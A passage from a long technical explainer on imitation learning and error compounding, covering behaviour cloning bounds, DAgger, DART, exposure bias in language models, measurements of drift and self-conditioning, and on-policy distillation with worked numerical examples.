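Nobody can drive out of the swamp, not even the expert. An older example has no such trap. Imagine a program that writes a string of zeros and ones by copying the previous symbol, and slips with probability ε each time. The correct string is all zeros. When an engineer tests it on correct prefixes, its error rate is ε. When it continues its own output, a single slip starts a row of ones that lasts until another slip happens to switch it back. A program like this makes the number of mistakes given by a formula of Kääriäinen's from 2006, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell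 (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

For small ε this too grows in proportion to εT².

### Some numbers

Suppose a clone has the same probability ε of going wrong at every step while it is on course. The expected number of bad steps in a run then depends heavily on what happens after an error:

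| After an error | T = 100, ε = 0.01 | T = 100, ε = 0.001 | T = 200, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clone is back on course at the next step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The clone stays wrong until another slip reverses it | 28.7 | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| The clone never recovers | 37.2 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound, εT² | 100 | 10 | 40 |

The figure of 37.2 is the sum, over all 100 steps, of the probability that the clone has gone wrong by step t, 1 − 0.99^t. When ε is small, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the expected number of wrong steps for a clone that never recovers, but only doubles it for one that recovers at once.

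The bound is well above 37 because it allows for errors at the worst possible moment. With an average error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the clone could always go wrong at the first step when it would never have gone wrong later, and all 100 steps would then be bad. If the errors are spread evenly, the exact count in step 3 of the proof lowers the bound to 50.5. The true figure is lower still, because a clone can go wrong for the first time only once.

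### What the bound takes for granted

The bound holds for any policy with error rate ε, however the engineer trained it, but it doesn't specify how many demonstrations are needed to reach that rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, for tasks with a limited number of states, S, cloning from N demonstrations can reduce the error rate to about S/N, and therefore the extra cost to about ST²/N. Foster and colleagues have since shown that, under some conditions, a clone's extra cost grows only linearly with T.

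The bound also assumes that a clone can incur a penalty at every step, but many tasks only succeed or fail at the end. For these, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to get a bound of Tε, since a run can fail only once. Failure can still be common. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, Tε is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out failure in every run, and a clone that has the same 1 per cent chance of error at each step and never recovers would fail in 63 per cent of runs.

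T can also be shorter than the full run. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) recommends treating it as an effective horizon, which is roughly how long the effects of one mistake can last. A driver who drifts within a wide lane soon returns to the middle, so drifting at the start of a journey makes no difference an hour later.

The proof assumes that the clone has learned nothing about how to recover from errors. This is pessimistic, since a clone may act sensibly in a state that resembles its training data. But good demonstrations rarely show recovery, so the obvious remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the states the clone reaches.

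### DAgger

*Offline imitation* is learning from a fixed set of expert trajectories. In *online imitation*, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right actions for the states the learner reaches. Parvaz, the flight system whose trainer could interrupt the autopilot and correct it, was an early, informal example of online imitation.

Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each step. The engineer trains a policy for step 1 on the expert's actions, runs it for that step, and then has the expert take over to provide data for step 2. The engineer trains a second policy on that data, runs the two policies in order to reach step 3, and so on. Each policy is therefore trained on the same mix of states it will be used on. This works for short tasks, but a task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

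Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found a way to do it with a single policy. They called their algorithm DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of state and action to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
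5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The policy stays in control while the expert labels its data. In a driving game, the program records the expert's steering but does not apply it, so the policy keeps making its own mistakes. If the kart drifts towards the edge of the track, the next training set includes pictures taken near the edge, paired with the expert's steering away from it. Keeping the old data in the training set prevents the policy from getting worse at driving in the middle.

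An optional refinement lets the expert control a share of the steps, chosen at random, and that share shrinks each round. Without this, the first few policies, which are poor, would fill the dataset with states that a better policy never visits.

### A linear bound, if the expert can recover

DAgger's guarantee depends on a number u, which is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost, in any state the learner might reach, if the expert takes over for the rest of the run. A mistake here is any action the expert would not have taken. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the task is *recoverable*.

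Now consider runs in which the learner controls the first part and the expert controls the rest. If the learner hands over at the very start, the cost is the expert's, and if it never hands over, the cost is the learner's. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, and then adds at most u. There are T such moves between the expert's run and the learner's run. If the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε, this gives

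J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

For ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. But ε now means the error rate in the states that the *learner* reaches, and behaviour cloning does nothing to keep that rate low.

DAgger does, because it trains on those states. But its policy changes every round, and so do the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues handle this with a result from online learning, which studies predictors that receive a new and possibly unhelpful set of data each round. A *no-regret* method is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy picked in hindsight. Training on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one lowest point). So after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies the linear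 bound, apart from a small constant. The ε in that bound is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected.

DAgger can still perform poorly for two reasons. The learner may be too simple to copy the expert in such a wide range of states, which makes ε large. The proof also requires convexity, which neural networks lack, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it.

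The more serious condition is that the expert must be able to recover from mistakes. At the fork, one wrong turn increases the total loss by T even if the expert takes over straight afterwards, so u = T and the bound is εT² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that DAgger and other methods that query the expert can't improve on cloning in the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* calls recovery within a single step "often a very strong requirement". *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), however, constructs a task with N₁ states from which the expert can recover. To have an even chance of getting within T/2 of the expert's total on this task, a clone needs a number of demonstrations at least proportional to T × N₁. So the case for online imitation is strongest when mistakes are easy to correct but demonstrations rarely show how to correct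 them.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. They chose a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A person showed how to steer, and the learner set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images.

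Training on more of the expert's laps did not improve behaviour cloning, since most of those laps were nearly the same. Bagnell says it fell three or four times per lap. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier online method from Ross and Bagnell that mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

Bagnell also rules out the usual explanations for a poor learner. The clone's error on held-out images was close to its error on the training images, so it had not simply memorised them. A weighted sum was not too crude a controller either, because DAgger used the same kind and stayed on the track. However, the game is a milder test than the theory because it puts a fallen kart back in the centre of the track, ending a run of errors that, in the proof, could continue to the end of the lap.

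A clone gets no such help in Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner chose combinations of four buttons from what was on the screen. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its demonstrations did not cover being right against one. The clone sometimes ended up there and got stuck. More demonstrations did not help. With DAgger, the learner reached the same position in early rounds, was given the expert's action for it and learned to get free.

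A controller trained with DAgger for 20 rounds, with 5,000 new data points a round, moved Mario an average distance of 2,980 on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. The average was slightly higher, at 3,030, when the expert also controlled some of the steps during training, with its share halving each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's control kept the dataset from filling up with pictures of Mario stuck in one place.

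Another experiment tested DAgger on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that looked at each letter separately got 82 per cent of letters right. Giving it the previous letter as a clue, and training it with the correct previous letter, raised this to 83.6 per cent. Training it with DAgger, using its own guesses as the clues, raised it to 85.5 per cent. The differences are much smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong guess changes only the clue, not the image of the next letter.

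DAgger has also worked outside games. Bagnell describes a controller that steered an aircraft through a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Its failures came largely from its narrow field of view. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

### The price of asking the expert

DAgger's kart had used about 15,000 labelled images by the time it stopped falling off the track. Someone had to supply the steering for each image, most of the time while watching a kart that did not respond to it. Foster and colleagues note that access to an expert during training can be costly or infeasible, and that offline imitation remains the dominant approach in practice. A computer program is a much more convenient expert than a person, and methods based on DAgger for training language models mostly use another model as the expert.

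Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, list three drawbacks of DAgger. Correcting a robot can be tedious for people, a half-trained robot may get into dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing. They propose leaving the expert in control but adding random noise to the controls. The expert then has to correct small deviations constantly, and the recording contains both the deviations and the corrections. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose, but with DART the expert provides the corrections, so nobody has to calculate them.

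Too little noise has no effect, and too much makes the task hard to demonstrate. Laskey and colleagues set the noise to resemble the clone's errors. They first train a clone on some demonstrations and measure how far, and in which directions, its actions differ from the expert's. They then add noise with the same pattern, scaled up or down, to the expert's actions during further demonstrations. The training label is the action the expert intended, without the noise.

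The DART paper compared the methods on four simulated walking and running bodies, with a trained network as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning fell short on two. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's score during training by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies DAgger ran to collect data scored 80 per cent below the expert. On a real humanoid robot, such policies could cause many falls. Retraining DAgger less often saved computing time but made its results on the humanoid much worse.

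Four people taught a real robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Ordinary cloning succeeded 49 per cent of the time. DART succeeded 79 per cent of the time when the noise had three times the variance of the clone's measured error, and 72 per cent when it had six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was more than the people giving the demonstrations could handle. In the simulations, untuned noise of equal strength in every direction did poorly and produced unsafe policies.

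DART still leaves the expert close to the right course, so it teaches recovery from small errors rather than large ones. It also doesn't help when the learner has enough data and can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, though Laskey and colleagues thought this unlikely in practical robotics.

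## Do language models drift off course as they write?

A language model trained by teacher forcing learns to continue text written by people, but in use it has to continue text it has generated itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to real text. This is distribution shift in text generation, and the worry is again that errors will compound. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice.

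### Scheduled sampling

An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed that, before each prediction, the model receive the true previous word with probability ε and otherwise a word it had predicted itself. An untrained model's guesses are close to random, so ε starts at 1 and falls during training.

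Bengio and colleagues tested the method on writing captions for photographs, using BLEU-4, a score based on how many short word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team won a major captioning competition with it that year. A model that received only its own words throughout training scored 11.2. When the team instead replaced true words with random words from the vocabulary, the model scored 29.2. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from noisier training rather than from exposing the model to its own mistakes.

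Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger, but it has no expert to supply the correct next word. The target is always the next word of the reference sentence, whatever the model has just written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" a second time.

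Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that more data can't fix this. A training objective is *consistent* if a flexible enough model, given unlimited data, ends up with the true probabilities. Huszár proved that scheduled sampling lacks this property, using texts of just two symbols. Suppose that every text is either AA or BB, and that both are equally common. After an A, the right prediction is always A. But when the training program replaces the true first letter with the model's guess, the guess is unrelated to the second letter, which is then A half the time and B half the time. Once the model has learned that A and B are equally common in first place, the best prediction it can make for the second letter x₂ after a first letter z is

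ε · P(x₂ | z) + (1 − ε) · P(x₂),

where P(x₂ | z) is the true probability after z and P(x₂) is how common the letter is in second place overall. With ε at 0.5, the model predicts A after A only 75 per cent of the time. With ε at 0, the figure is 50 per cent, and half of what the model writes is AB or BA, which never occur in the data. Teacher forcing would get this example exactly right.

At ε = 0 the model has learned which symbols are common at each position and ignores everything it has written, so its own mistakes can't mislead it. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had worked on captions partly because training stopped well before ε reached 0.

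He also offered a different explanation for bad generated text. Teacher forcing heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that people write, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things that nobody would write. A model that can't fit the data perfectly therefore spreads its probability too widely, and sometimes writes nonsense even when all the preceding text was written by people.

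### Scoring whole sentences

Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model trained by teacher forcing and lets it write only the last two or three words of each sentence itself. The model receives a reward based on how well the finished sentence matches the reference. As training continues, the model writes more of each sentence, until it writes all of it. Reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress, because with a vocabulary of thousands of words a random policy almost never produces a good sentence.

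| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translating German | BLEU-4 | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning photographs | BLEU-4 | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

(ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output.)

MIXER makes two changes at once, training the model on its own words and directly on the score that researchers use to test it. The summarisation results suggest that the second change mattered a great deal. MIXER scored 9.32 on BLEU when the reward was BLEU, but only 5.80 when the reward was ROUGE, which is worse than the 8.16 from teacher forcing. If most of the benefit came from removing exposure bias, both versions should have beaten teacher forcing on BLEU.

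### Attempts to measure it

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested directly for this drift in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. If a model's own text throws it off course, it should write better after real text. They trained a model on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and gave it the opening of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens of either the real article or the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, and the team scored how closely these resembled real articles. On every measure, real text improved the score by less than 1 per cent, and the gap did not widen meaningfully as the supplied passage got longer.

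These scores can't show whether a continuation suits the particular text before it. That requires the true probability of each next word, which nobody knows for human writing. He and colleagues therefore treated a large model's output as the "real" text and trained a smaller model on it, so that they could compare the two models' probabilities directly. The small model's predictions were at most about 3 per cent further from the large model's after its own text than after the real text, again with no upward trend. When they shuffled the words of the real text, the error almost doubled, so the test could detect a bad context.

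They also asked people to rate the continuations from 0 to 5. The average rating for quality was 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's text. The average ratings for how well the continuation fitted the context were 3.93 and 3.80. Some difference in fit is inevitable, because it is harder to write a continuation that fits a worse passage.

After a passage of shuffled words, the model went back to writing fairly normal sentences, and the effect of the shuffling faded as it wrote more. He and colleagues call this self-recovery. By contrast, Ross and Bagnell's proof assumes that a clone may never return once it leaves the expert's path. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context completely would also pass their test.

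Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They treated teacher forcing as behaviour cloning and tried to measure the accumulation of error that Ross and Bagnell's theory allows. They had a small, 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, each from a 50-token opening to a total of up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the expert. At each token they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the expert's, first on real text and then on text the model had written.

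Arora and colleagues found that the total error grew faster than the length of the text, and describe the growth as nearly quadratic. They also found that the ways of choosing tokens with the most extra error produced much more repetitive text:

| How the program chooses tokens | Extra error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, which follows the five best candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
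| At random, according to the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |

"Extra error" is the error a model accumulates beyond what it would have accumulated by making errors at the same rate as on real text. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, can't detect extra error because researchers compute perplexity on real text.

The effect was smaller than "nearly quadratic" suggests. Over about 500 tokens, the total error could in theory reach some 500 times what it would be without accumulation, but the measured total was 1.4 to 1.7 times. The extra error is also only loosely linked to repetition. Beam search had the most extra error but produced less repetition than always choosing the most probable token. All three rows come from the same model, trained once, so a good part of the repetition must depend on how the program chooses tokens.

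The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues looked at short passages and mostly chose tokens at random, the method that produced the least extra error in the later study. Their stand-in for the expert had also written all the small model's training text. Arora and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert, and it may not have scored GPT-2's stranger passages reliably. Both studies found that the model did worse on its own text, and neither found anything close to the worst case. Shen and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that a model fine-tuned by teacher forcing will drift into "total logical collapse", but their argument is mainly theoretical, and these measurements do not support it as a general rule.

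### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made a simpler argument in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer away from anything correct. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct. With e = 0.01, that chance is 37 per cent at 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent at 500. If the formula holds, a model that writes one token at a time will almost always fail at long answers unless its error rate is extremely low.

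The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument assumes the chance of error is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, and that a model never corrects itself. The argument also depends on what counts as an error.

Independence matters because errors may be concentrated in certain questions. Suppose a model answers nine out of ten questions perfectly but gets one token in ten wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 0.01, but it gets nine answers out of ten right, instead of the 37 in 100 expected if errors were independent. The average error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to how many answers are correct, unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

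Correcting errors has a similar effect. If the model corrects nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, only one token in 1,000 causes lasting damage, and the probability of a correct 100-token answer rises to 90 per cent. The model studied by He and colleagues could resume writing normal sentences after nonsense, although this is much easier than finding a mistake in a proof.

The definition of an error matters most when estimating e. As the Canberra example showed, a token can differ from the reference without being a mistake. A long reply may have thousands of acceptable wordings, and a token leads to failure only if no correct answer can follow it. The rate at which a model's tokens differ from its demonstrations is easy to measure, but it can be far higher than LeCun's e.

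Even with its assumptions intact, the formula has a more hopeful side. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to give the longest task that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent to 6,931. Each gain makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it is less than one percentage point and looks negligible on a test of single steps.

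### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to AI agents. His model measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and assumes that an agent has a constant *hazard*, so it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. Each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. The formula is the same as Sinha and colleagues', with minutes in place of steps.

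METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures these half-success lengths. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. On the constant-hazard model, the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 18 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, a level the best models had by then reached.

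These figures show that e is not a fixed property of models that write one token at a time, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both write this way and GPT-5 can do tasks some sixty times as long. A given model's failure rate may not be constant, however, because a rate that changed during the task could produce the same half-success length.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant during a task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

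A model with a steady 99 per cent accuracy per turn would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. The models' accuracy also fell as they went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

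Accuracy could have fallen only because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly as accurate as at the start. The more errors the team added, the more new errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Larger models were less affected by length but just as vulnerable to their own mistakes.

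Behaviour cloning offers a plausible explanation. Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents as their writers would, and a writer who has got ten sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. A model that continues the pattern is accurately imitating a careless writer. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the same ability may lead them to pick up mistakes. On this account, unfamiliar contexts are only part of the cause of exposure bias. A page of wrong answers may be quite familiar from pretraining, and the model continues it with more wrong answers.

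Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which work through each turn before answering, stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at a task as well as to continue a text. The other is that the thinking models did not keep their earlier reasoning in context and seldom referred to earlier answers.

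Some evidence supports the second reason. When the team removed older turns from an ordinary model's context, it made fewer errors and kept going for longer. This works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but not for tasks that depend on something said much earlier. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn helped much less, because the checks filled the context and the models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

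Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, no ordinary model tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5, with reasoning, stayed above 80 per cent accuracy for up to 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

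### When the world answers back

A mistake in a single answer changes only the model's own text. In a conversation, it also changes what the user says next, and when the model uses tools, it changes the files, web pages and test results the model sees next.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor trained on an expert's recorded lessons. The tutor makes a small logical error in its first reply, and the student gets confused or points it out. The expert did not make that error, so the tutor has to deal with a mistake and a student reaction that were not in the lessons.

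Wang and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to whole turns. At the same error rate per turn, doubling a conversation from ten turns to twenty almost quadruples the worst-case loss of reward. In practice, many users will help to correct a conversation that has drifted.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer measured drift in programming agents cloned from a stronger model. He used another language model to convert each run, up to a given turn, into a list of numbers representing its content. He then compared the spread of the student's runs with that of the expert's. The gap grew steadily with each turn and was about the same for students of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two sets of the expert's own runs stayed close together, so the gap wasn't due to variation between runs alone.

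This shows that clones end up in different situations from their expert, but it doesn't show that those situations are bad. Lauffer points out that an agent can diverge without making a mistake, by tackling the bug in a different way. But if a student has learned only from the expert's runs, even a sensible alternative leads to states its training didn't cover.

Errors in an agent's notes can also throw off its later steps. Because web pages are long, Ishmam and Marino's web agent keeps only the latest page in its context, along with its own earlier reasoning, plans and notes. If it writes down the wrong order number and then moves to another page, the right number is no longer in its context, and every later step relies on the note. Correcting a single click would not correct the note.

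Sinha and colleagues read through failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for cases where agents repeated or built on their earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a text-based household game. These estimates are rough, since it is often a matter of opinion which step was wrong. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents recovered from a mistake and succeeded.

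Feedback from the environment can also make recovery easier. A failed test or a puzzled user gives the model evidence that something is wrong, which it lacks when it writes alone. But the model must still have learned how to respond to that evidence, and an expert who seldom fails a test provides few examples of how to recover.

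## How can a language model be taught on its own mistakes?

DAgger corrects a clone by asking the expert what to do in the states the clone reaches. No person could do this for a language model at scale, because every token is a separate decision, but another language model can. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a response, a teacher model gives a probability for each token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour, and it is on-policy when the training text comes from the model being trained.

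Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the method in its general form in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They credit ImitKD, a 2020 method, with first making the link to imitation learning, but ImitKD still trained partly on a fixed dataset.

### One round of training

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from October 2025, describes a simple version:

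1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the teacher's log probability from the student's. The difference is the token's penalty.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with a positive penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely.

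The next round uses the updated student, so the training text changes as the student does.

Take the prompt "Name the capital of Australia" again, with the same student as before and some invented probabilities for a teacher:

| First token | Student | Teacher | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.32 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 |

If the student writes "Sydney", the update makes that token much less likely. If it writes "The", the penalty is zero and the update changes nothing, whereas SFT on the reference answer lowered the probability of "The". A teacher model can assign probability to many correct wordings.

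If the student writes "Sydney" and then adds a full stop, the full stop gets almost no penalty, because the teacher would probably have put one there too. Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example, a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. A teacher with 235 billion parameters heavily penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

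### Whose text, and what signal?

The names of training methods obscure two separate choices: who produces the states the student trains on, and what information the student gets there. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, sets them out side by side, roughly as follows:

| Method | Source of the states | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed demonstrations | The expert's next token |
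| Offline distillation | The teacher's responses | The teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| DAgger | The learner | The expert's action |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | A reward |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities or continuations |

Alpaca, for example, was both offline distillation and ordinary behaviour cloning.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but often gives it only one reward per response. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is, and doesn't identify the mistake. A teacher model scores every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token's penalty depends only on that token, not on the tokens that follow. The company tried including later tokens and saw no improvement.

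### Forward and reverse KL

To move the student towards the teacher, the program needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. If P(c) is the teacher's probability for an output c and Q(c) is the student's, then

forward KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)],

reverse KL = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)],

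with both sums running over all possible outputs. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly. Forward KL weights each output by how often the teacher produces it, so it is high when the student rarely writes something that the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each output by how often the student produces it, so it is high when the student often writes something that the teacher rarely would. The average penalty in the Canberra example is a reverse KL:

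0.5 × (−0.32) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.44 nats.

The choice matters most when the student is too limited to match the teacher. Suppose a teacher has to name a large American city. It answers "New York" 49 per cent of the time and "Los Angeles" 49 per cent, and makes the slips "New Angeles" and "Los York" 1 per cent of the time each. The student is so simple that its choice of second word can't depend on its first. Two such students compare as follows:

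| Student | New York | Los Angeles | Slips | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each word half the time | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Picks "New" and "York" 98% of the time | 96% | 0.04% | 4% | 3.14 | 0.67 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability over both cities, even though half its answers are nonsense. Reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always writes the same real city, and it would be equally low if that city were Los Angeles. With unlimited demonstrations from the teacher, SFT minimises forward KL, which fits Huszár's explanation for why models trained by teacher forcing sometimes write nonsense.

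For a whole response, reverse KL is the sum of the reverse KLs at each token, averaged over responses that the student writes. Forward KL is calculated the same way, except that the teacher writes the responses. Reverse KL therefore naturally suits on-policy training, but developers can apply either measure, token by token, to text from either model.

### Results on small models

Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 model from Google with about 3 billion parameters as the teacher, and T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters as the students. They fine-tuned the students first, because a teacher can't usefully correct text that is mostly nonsense. Averaged over student sizes, the gain from on-policy distillation was 2.1 times the gain from standard distillation on news summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school mathematics.

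It also needed less data. The smallest student did better when trained on 5 per cent of the news articles, without human summaries, than after offline distillation on all the articles with their summaries. In mathematics, once the student wrote at least 25 per cent of the training text, results generally improved as its share increased.

The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was far better than forward KL for instruction tuning on the FLAN data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this may be because it makes the student focus on the main thing an instruction asks for. Forward KL did well in mathematics, and measures between the two did best in translation. In summarisation, moving towards reverse KL made the summaries less varied but often better, especially when the student chose tokens more randomly.

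### How much computing does it save?

Thinking Machines Lab started from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems worked out by another reasoning model brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a competition test of 30 hard mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 updates.

The company extended the trend from a shorter SFT run to estimate that SFT would need about 2 million problems to reach the same score. Nobody ran the longer SFT, and the company acknowledged that progress might have stalled. If that estimate is right, on-policy distillation used one-ninth as much additional computing as SFT if the worked solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if a teacher had to write them first.

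The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from Qwen's own developers, whose figures Thinking Machines Lab reproduces:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In a more controlled experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy. Distillation only copies that strategy, so the search must already have been done.

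On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that a model has lost. The company trained an instruction-tuned model on internal documents mixed with ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83 per cent and the document score to 41 per cent.

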